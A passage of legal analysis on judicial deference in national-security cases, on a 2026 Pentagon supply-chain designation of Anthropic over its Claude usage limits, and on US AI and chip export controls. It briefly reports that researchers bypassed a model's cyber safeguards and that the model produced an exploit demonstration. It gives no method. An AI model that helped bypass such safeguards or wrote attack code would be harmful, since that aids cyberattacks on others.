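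Judges seem more willing to examine authority, procedure and proportionality than to deny that a threat exists. In *The Zamora*, *Youngstown* and Belmarsh, they ruled against the government without disputing the danger. Ruling this way is safer for a court because a government that lacks authority can still ask the legislature for it. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on emergency tariffs also depended on what a statute allowed.

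Two cases only partly fit this pattern. In *Milligan*, Justice Davis's majority held that the danger in Indiana was too slight for martial law, and in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the justices judged the government's prediction of harm. Both courts could assess the danger without taking an official's word for it, because Davis relied on public facts and the 1971 justices could consult the documents.

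The pattern is also unreliable in the other direction, since the government has won cases on questions in which judges are experts. *Liversidge* was about the meaning of a few words in a regulation, and the GCHQ case was about whether ministers had followed a fair procedure.

The evidence that courts wait until the danger has passed is weaker. *Milligan* fits well. Davis wrote in his opinion, reprinted in the American Institute in Taiwan's *Ex Parte Milligan*, that judges could discuss the question calmly "now that the public safety is assured". Teaching American History's *Ex parte Milligan* contrasts the case with *Ex parte Quirin* (1942), in which the Court allowed the military trial, during the Second World War, of a captured American it treated as an enemy combatant. But the government's other four defeats in the table came while the conflict or threat continued, as did the August 2026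 ruling for Anthropic. The unions also lost the GCHQ case despite nearly three quiet years.

Judges' views of what is at stake may explain these outcomes better than timing does. The government won *Liversidge*, *Korematsu* and *Quirin* during a war for national survival, when judges were asked to question decisions about suspected enemies. The stakes were lower in the cases it lost. Truman's war was in Korea, and *The Zamora*, although decided in the middle of the First World War, concerned a cargo for which the government could pay. Time matters most for whether courts admit their mistakes. British judges took nearly forty years to disown *Liversidge*, and the Supreme Court took more than seventy to disown *Korematsu*.

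### The defence of deference

Defenders of judicial deference usually argue that officials know more than judges, that open court is the wrong place for secrets, and that ministers, unlike judges, answer to voters.

The Belmarsh case partly supports the argument from expertise. Seven months after the Lords accepted that there was an emergency, suicide bombers killed 52 people in London, so the government's assessment of the threat was better than its critics allowed. But three of the four bombers were born in Britain, and the detention scheme did not cover British suspects. The judges were right to defer to the government on the threat but not on how to respond to it.

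Comparing judges with officials, as Posner and Vermeule do, tends to hide disagreement among the officials, which weakens the argument for deference. In *Korematsu*, some officials knew more than the Court, but they disagreed with the case that Fahy presented. Judges who defer to "the government" may be deferring to the lawyer who chose which experts to mention. If the justices had asked for the underlying reports, they might have learned that the Navy's own specialist contradicted the army, even though they would not have become experts on espionage.

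SIAC read secret material in every detention case, which shows that judges can examine sensitive evidence without publishing it. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, challenged the material on the suspect's behalf but could not discuss it with him without permission. But SIAC needed only reasonable grounds for suspicion to uphold a certificate, a standard it placed well below the balance of probabilities, and it cancelled just one of the sixteen. One detainee refused to take part because he thought the outcome was already decided.

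A low cancellation rate could mean that the government chose its suspects carefully rather than that the tribunal was too trusting. Carlile believed that every control order the courts confirmed would have met a stricter test. But he also reported that the government dropped three people's orders when the Lords required it to disclose more of its case. Baroness Hale, a judge who considered the control-order system, warned that governments tend to overstate the need for secrecy in terrorism cases. Judges therefore have reason to test the government's claims of secrecy as well as its evidence.

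The argument from accountability is that voters and legislators can correct the executive. Just after *Liversidge*, The Spectator (1941) treated the law as settled but left it to the public and Parliament to decide whether they preferred Atkin's version. In the Belmarsh case, the attorney general made a related argument, calling judicial decisions undemocratic. Bingham replied that Parliament itself had told judges to review such measures, in the Human Rights Act, and that the judges' declaration left the statute in force until Parliament changed it.

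Elections also protect some people much better than others. The Belmarsh detainees were foreigners, and the removal of Japanese Americans was popular. Congress apologised and paid compensation to the survivors, but not until 1988. The steel companies and national newspapers that won in court could have made their case to the public instead.

Jackson drew a different conclusion from the limits of judges' knowledge. In *Korematsu* he doubted that courts could ever assess a military order, because they would have to accept the army's account of why it was necessary. He thought they should therefore refuse to enforce such an order against a civilian, since a ruling that approved it would become a precedent for any later official who claimed an urgent need. This would have spared Korematsu his conviction but would not have stopped the army from removing him, because Jackson did not think courts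 should interfere with the army directly.

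## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic in the courts

In 2026 two federal courts reviewed nearly identical decisions by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth to designate the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and disagreed about whether they were lawful. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) Hegseth had acted after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its model, Claude. A judge in California found that he had used a security power to punish a critic, but an appeals court in Washington found that he had good reason to see the company's control over Claude as a risk.

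### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin recounts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Northern District of California, 2026) that the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic's terms let the department use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not technically enforce them or see how the department used the model.

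In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

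Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Only invoking the Act could have overridden the limits directly, and he did not do so.

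Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave those that depended on it six months to do so. Just over an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and directed his department to designate it. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

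Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, set out the formal reasons in a four-page risk memorandum on Monday 2 March, the first working day after Hegseth's post. Hegseth signed the designations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes that define "supply chain risk" differently. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified military networks, according to Lawfare, a publication on national-security law. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from a 2018 act on the security of federal purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas sets out its terms in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

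| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | The same first two, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| What it protects | The department's national-security systems | Information technology that federal agencies use |
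| Less intrusive measures | The secretary must find in writing that none is reasonably available | The agency head must find the same |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it | Before the decision, unless an urgent security interest justifies a delay |
| Where to challenge it | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one in San Francisco and one in Washington, for the reason given in the last row of the table. The older statute also bars court review when the government limits disclosure of its decision. Lawfare described several possible ways around that bar, but the department put its whole record on the public docket.

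In the first decisions, Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during a military conflict. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* (2026).

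### The department's case and the company's

The department's argument starts with the way Anthropic trains values and restrictions into Claude. A customer cannot inspect the finished model and predict everything it will refuse to do. Michael warned that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He said Anthropic had suggested that officials call it in real time when they needed an exception to its limits. He also cited an overseas operation in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026.

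An army needs to know that its tools will work, and a supplier that objects to some lawful missions is less dependable than one that does not. The department also argued that cancelling its own contracts would not have been enough, because other contractors could still deliver systems containing Claude. *Pentagon Defends Anthropic Security Risk Label At DC Circ* (Setty, 2026) reported that the department told the D.C. Circuit in May that Hegseth had acted well within his statutory discretion. Thayer, who later criticised the California ruling, filed the only outside brief supporting the department in the D.C. Circuit case.

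Anthropic answered that stating a limit openly is the opposite of sabotage. The department had worked under the two prohibitions for about two years without calling them a security risk. Once a model is delivered to the department's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read users' questions. Each new version is a complete replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the department that the company did not object to the use of Claude in the disputed operation.

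Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from knowing how its models behave and where they fail. The company did not claim a right to run military operations. Its argument is good for autonomous weapons, where the main question is how reliable the model is, but less convincing for surveillance. There, the company's objection was largely that the law had fallen behind, and a developer has no special authority to decide what the law should allow. Anthropic did not need that authority to refuse a sale, however. Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, from groups including retired military officers, former judges and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google.

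### The California ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. She found the record thin because Michael's memorandum contained the government's entire rationale. Nothing in the record explained how Anthropic could interfere with a model it had already delivered. On 17 March Michael had told the court that the company might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later his second declaration discussed only the risk from new versions. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind, which left the department's distrust of Anthropic as the only concern specific to the company.

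Lin held that this did not meet the definition in section 3252, which she read as covering covert acts by an adversary, not open disagreement over a contract. The department had also broken its own rules, which required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Instead, the assessment came from Michael, who was still negotiating the contract. Hegseth declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but neither the record nor his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed any. The government conceded that no statute allowed him to forbid military contractors from dealing with Anthropic.

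On its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the measures. The government then had to show that it would have taken the same measures without those statements. Lin found the motive in the officials' own words. For example, Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The measures also went far beyond the supposed danger. Even the agency that regulates housing finance announced that it was ending all use of Claude.

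She also compared what officials said with what they did, and concluded that the security reasons appeared to be a pretext:

- Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.
- The day after Hegseth signed it, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract to say "I think we are very close here".
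- In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model.

The first of these facts is weaker evidence than the email. A product can be essential even if its supplier is unreliable, so the first fact is consistent with a real fear of being cut off. But a department that seriously suspected a company of sabotage would probably not welcome a new contract with it. The email is more consistent with the department mainly wanting its contract term, which is how the D.C. Circuit later understood the dispute.

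Anthropic also won on due process. Lin held that the government must normally give a domestic company notice and a chance to reply before labelling it a security risk and barring it from public contracts, and that the department had not shown that the matter was urgent. A reply could have corrected the department's mistake about Anthropic's access to Claude. She relied heavily on *Hesai*, a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about a firm the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company.

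Anthropic lost its claim that Trump's order exceeded the president's powers altogether, the kind of argument that had defeated Truman in *Youngstown*. Lin held that a few passing references to procurement law did not show that the president clearly lacked constitutional authority. She still blocked agencies from carrying out the order, on the ground that it was retaliation. Her ruling leaves open whether a president could ban a supplier across the government for a legitimate reason. It also lets the department use ordinary means to stop buying Claude.

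### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under section 4713 by two votes to one. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic admitted that it trained restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The argument over the overseas operation then left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

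The majority's main point was that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. The judges, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic argued that it had no remote switch. The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in every new version, and that the department could not keep using old versions for ever.

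They rejected the other objections too:

- **Less intrusive measures.** Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow review of every contractor's use of Claude.
- **Notice.** Any mistake was harmless, because the department sent its evidence on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to change his mind. The need to act quickly also satisfied due process.
- **Free speech.** The department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

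Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She interpreted "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it means intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, the law therefore did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* wrongly reports that she thought Anthropic fell within the definition.

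The text partly supports the majority's reading, since Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law has "an adversary". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, while the law's legislative history points to narrower threats. The majority's reading is also a problem in practice because every leading developer trains restrictions into its models, so nearly all could meet this definition and the secretary could choose which to exclude. He must still find that the exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work. If courts review those findings lightly, the statute comes close to a self-judging clause.

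### Why the courts disagreed

Much of the disagreement about the meaning of supply-chain risk comes from differences between the two statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. But Henderson read the same 2018 text as her two colleagues and still reached a result close to Lin's, so the wording alone did not settle the case.

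The statutes also affected how much the evidence had to prove. Lin looked for signs that Anthropic might secretly sabotage its model and found none. The D.C. majority required only that the company could change how Claude works in ways that might prevent the department from using it, and Anthropic's own account of its training largely established that.

The judges also interpreted similar facts differently, and the differences between the statutes do not explain why. The D.C. majority treated Claude's past refusals as a warning. In its California briefs, the government repeatedly cited refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Both laws require a finding that nothing less intrusive would work. Lin wanted to see the reasoning behind that finding,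 whereas the D.C. majority accepted a general explanation. The D.C. judges did have a somewhat fuller record, because the department had since reconsidered and confirmed its decision.

Both courts assessed motive under the First Amendment, and Hegseth's post of 27 February was part of both cases. Lin counted Anthropic's public criticism during the negotiations as protected speech, while the majority focused on the company's wider support for AI regulation and found that this support had not caused the exclusion. Lin was also reviewing the government-wide ban and the boycott, which made it easier to infer an intent to punish.

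Neither account of the motive fits all the facts. The majority's view was that the government excluded Anthropic because it refused the term, but this is hard to reconcile with the government's statement to Lin that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. Lin concluded from the same statement that accepting the term would not have prevented the exclusion, but on 24 February Hegseth had offered to let Anthropic avoid exclusion by accepting it.

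The judges differed most over how much to defer to the government. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Their ruling leaves it to the secretary to weigh the risks of a new technology, much as the Supreme Court accepted a plausible security reason in *Trump v. Hawaii*. Lin acknowledged that she owed the government deference, but examined whether its conduct was consistent with its reasons.

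Tuli (2026) argues in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* that courts must separate genuine security judgements from pretextual ones. Under that approach, the department would deserve the most deference on what its operations require. It would deserve much less on how Claude works, because its first account of Anthropic's access was wrong.

Politics is only a partial explanation. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and Biden appointed Lin. But a Republican president also appointed Henderson, who sat on the panel that refused to suspend the designation in April.

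### The rehearing petition and the position in December 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues mainly that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, excuses him from giving the advance notice that Congress required, and conflicts with Lin's decision and earlier precedent. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request.

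The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence, though, without a count of the similar requests the court turned down.

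The California case may also continue. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit against Lin's first order on 2 April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against the August ruling too, but it is unclear whether it has.

No change had become public by early December, so the section 4713 exclusion remained in force, while Lin's ruling still blocked the section 3252 designation, the government-wide ban and the boycott. Civilian agencies could use Claude, but the department's contractors had to keep it out of their work for the department. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider giving up Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. If many do, the exclusion could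 bring about much of the boycott that the government admitted it had no power to order.

Anthropic kept both prohibitions despite the two designations and lost its military business as a result. A supplier that depends more on defence contracts might give in sooner. Because Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, neither court had to decide whether the government could use the Act to force a developer to remove a safety limit.

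## Whether export controls stay tied to security

Judge Lin could test the Pentagon's motives because Anthropic had a right to sue and the department put its records on the public docket. Under American export law, companies have a much weaker right to sue and much less of the government's record is public, so Della Casa's suspicion that rulers use security as a pretext is especially hard to test. The government uses export law to decide who abroad may buy advanced chips, and in June 2026 it used that law to restrict access to two of Anthropic's models.

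### How export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system through the Export Administration Regulations, which mostly concern dual-use items. The regulations also cover "deemed exports". If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to China.

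Under the act, the government should use controls only as far as necessary to protect national security or significantly further foreign policy, and only after considering the effect on the American economy. Economic costs can therefore count against a control, but the act does not list raising revenue as a reason to impose one.

Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not have to take comments before a rule takes effect, and a company cannot use the statute to have a control struck down as arbitrary. A company can still argue that a control violates the Constitution or exceeds the powers Congress granted. Neither argument requires a court to examine whether the evidence supports the decision, though that is the best way to detect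 when security is a pretext. The United States maintains that WTO panels cannot review these controls either, because of the security clause in trade law.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement without publishing a rule. It can send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for a particular item, customer or use. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used these unpublished letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before issuing a broader public rule.

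The regulations also let American agencies, and to a lesser extent those of cooperating governments, obtain many controlled items for official use without applying for a licence. This licence exception has written conditions, which make it narrower than Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, but nobody outside the government reviews each use.

### The encryption cases

In the early 1990s the State Department controlled strong encryption as a munition. American intelligence agencies had a real reason to want this, because they could not easily read foreign targets' well-encrypted messages. But the controls stopped mathematicians from publishing their work online and American companies from selling products that foreign rivals could offer. In 1996 President Bill Clinton moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's list.

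Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him, two to one. It held that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express scientific ideas, so the licence requirement restrained speech before publication. Such a restraint needs limits on officials' discretion, a firm deadline and prompt review by a court. The panel found the regulations inadequate on all three, so the freedom from court review that had given officials flexibility was also one reason they lost.

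The full court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case. Commerce relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and the case ended without a final ruling on the constitutional question.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing code, but required a licence for the programs in electronic form. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the constitution protects source code as speech, but that national security could outweigh that protection if the government showed that its rules addressed a real harm. It sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new export rules.

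Commercial pressure probably did more than the courts to end the strict controls. Software companies were losing foreign sales, and online shopping needed strong encryption. After January 2000, companies could sell most encryption products abroad following a single government review. The cases are also an uncertain precedent for AI. Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish code for others to read, whereas a company that sells access to a model doesn't publish its code or weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

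### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes its three tiers: trusted allies had easy access to advanced chips, countries of concern faced strict denials, and the rest received quotas. The rule also controlled exports of model weights for the first time. It covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless their developers published the weights.

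BIS published the rule with its reasons, invited comments and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials to ignore it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The administration said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with other countries.

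Gupta and Reddie object that Commerce did not discuss the weapons risks the rule was meant to reduce. The act lets the government weigh economic and diplomatic harm, but Commerce had said four months earlier that security required these controls. It could have explained why the danger was smaller than it had thought or why the rule would not have worked.

The rule formally remained in place for another eighteen months, but the government did not enforce it. Quartz (2026) reported concerns that Chinese companies had used this period to obtain Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replied that companies headquartered in China had needed licences before the diffusion rule existed, and that its policy of non-enforcement had never covered them. If exporters misunderstood this, it was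 partly because the government had dropped the rule informally.

### Chip sales in return for a share of revenue

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, although the company had designed the chip to comply with earlier controls. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25 percent share.

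BIS changed its licensing policy to match in January 2026. According to Baker McKenzie, the agency began reviewing such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Exporters must certify that the United States has enough supply, have a third party test the chips there, and check who the customer is and who can use the chips remotely.

Officials defended selling the chips on security grounds, saying that Chinese developers who rely on American hardware are less likely to build up Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. The customer checks also serve security, but the payment does not. A chip is equally useful to the Chinese army whether or not the US Treasury receives a quarter of the price, so the payment cannot make a dangerous sale safe.

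The payments also raised legal problems, because the constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 act forbids fees for licence applications. For the H200, the administration used a tariff on chips that enter the United States before going abroad, which has a different legal basis. A legal challenge to either arrangement is unlikely, because the companies that pay have received licences worth far more than the payments and almost nobody else has a clear right to sue.

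### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for selected partners who defend computer systems. Three days later Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model in the United States or abroad.

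Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The concern came from Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that the method could help make a cyber weapon work, and that the government acted only after Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model had identified some software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic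 tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but it published its test results. The government published no evidence. If Anthropic's results are right, foreign attackers lost little when Fable became unavailable, because they could have used another model.

The letter's legal grounds were a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for the fear about foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported abilities. But the law firm says it is unprecedented to use that fear to require a licence for every foreign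 person in the world.

The section on emerging technologies calls for several departments to identify such technologies together, with a period for public comment. But according to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. It is unclear whether any earlier process had covered models like Anthropic's.

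Commerce also had to treat the use of a model as an export. A Fable user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, but never the model's weights or code. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that such remote access was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The bill would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought BIS lacked that power.

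Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that the rule on deemed exports leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can slowly work out the source code from it. Rozenshtein, who is more sympathetic to Commerce, thinks the regulations' definition of technology might cover a model's dangerous answers, but he doubts that this justifies banning all foreign access.

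The restrictions ended in two stages. On 26 June a second letter exempted a group of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June Commerce lifted the requirement for both models, and Fable became available again the next day.

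By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to provide staff to help test them. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, had sued on 23 June but dropped its case once the models returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court ruled on the letter.

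There is some evidence that hostility to Anthropic played a part. Hegseth, who was still defending his supply-chain designation in court, celebrated the letter, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The government also lifted the controls after Anthropic changed its safeguards, and both facts fit a genuine concern about cyberattacks. The most plausible explanation comes from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, which suggests that the government was trying to make AI safer but used the wrong legal tool, and that the letter targeted foreigners because export law was the only tool ready to use.

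A June executive order set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company take part, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. Export controls now put pressure on companies to join a pre-release review system that Congress has not enacted.

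RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts this with the EU's AI Office, which can demand access to a model under a published law. It also warns that allied countries have learned they can lose an American model overnight, and may turn to open models, including Chinese ones. If they do, the United States will have less control over the AI they use.

### The November 2026 rule on remote use of chips

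American rules stopped Chinese companies from importing the best chips, but not from renting them in data centres elsewhere. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely closed this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will use their chips to supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H200 chips.

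The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion to China. American-owned buyers there are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Data centres that already supply Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

This rule has a firmer legal basis than the letter to Anthropic because it controls the sale and use of physical chips, which BIS has long regulated. It does not depend on treating remote access as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without completely overturning it.

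BIS gave public reasons for the rule and is taking comments until 19 January 2027, although the rule took effect on 19 November. A long warning would have let Chinese companies rush to secure chips. That is a better reason for acting before taking comments than surprise at the gap, which the House had voted to close ten months earlier.

The rule does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos or products a user sees, because BIS thinks they pose less of a threat. That exception is reasonable as long as somebody checks how the chips are used, since the same hardware can train other models. The rule also has an exception for American-owned buyers, which helps American cloud companies compete. This exception has a security reason too, because BIS can enforce its rules more easily against American-owned buyers.

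Diplomacy affects the enforcement of these controls. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is under investigation on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, says Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with China. Commerce and the Justice Department replied that they had been pursuing the case since 2024. But S&P Global reported in July that BIS had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. The act allows the government to consider foreign policy, so this restraint may be lawful, but it weakens any claim that the controls are based only on an assessment of danger.

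| Measure | Stated purpose | Published reasons | Chance to contest it | Consistency with the security claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Keep advanced chips and model weights from rivals | Yes | Comments before most duties began | Good, though it relied heavily on computing power as a sign of danger |
| Its withdrawal, May 2025 | Relieve companies and improve relations with other countries | Yes, mostly economic and diplomatic | None beforehand | Weak; no account of how the danger had changed |
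| Revenue-share arrangements, 2025 | Keep Chinese buyers dependent on American chips | Few at first; conditions for the H200 followed in 2026 | Little; those who paid had no reason to sue | Poor for the payment, better for the customer checks |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Stop foreign misuse of the models | No | A lawsuit, which ended without a ruling | Mixed; a plausible threat, but a ban covering allies and staff |
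| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Stop Chinese companies from renting chips they cannot import | Yes | Comments after it took effect | Good, apart from uneven enforcement |

### Whether computing power measures the danger

Gupta and Reddie attribute these reversals to how the government measures risk. They argue that it has never defined the weaponisation of AI and has used computing power as a proxy because officials can count chips and operations. A threshold that is not based on a defined harm is easy to renegotiate when economic priorities change. The debate then turns to sales and competitiveness, and officials can describe whichever threshold is convenient as a security measure.

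They also argue that the thresholds miss real dangers, because a limit on the largest training runs would not affect some military systems. Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on hardware roughly fourteen times less powerful than an H200. Researchers have also found a Chinese dataset for training a system to recognise radar and missile equipment on American and allied warships.

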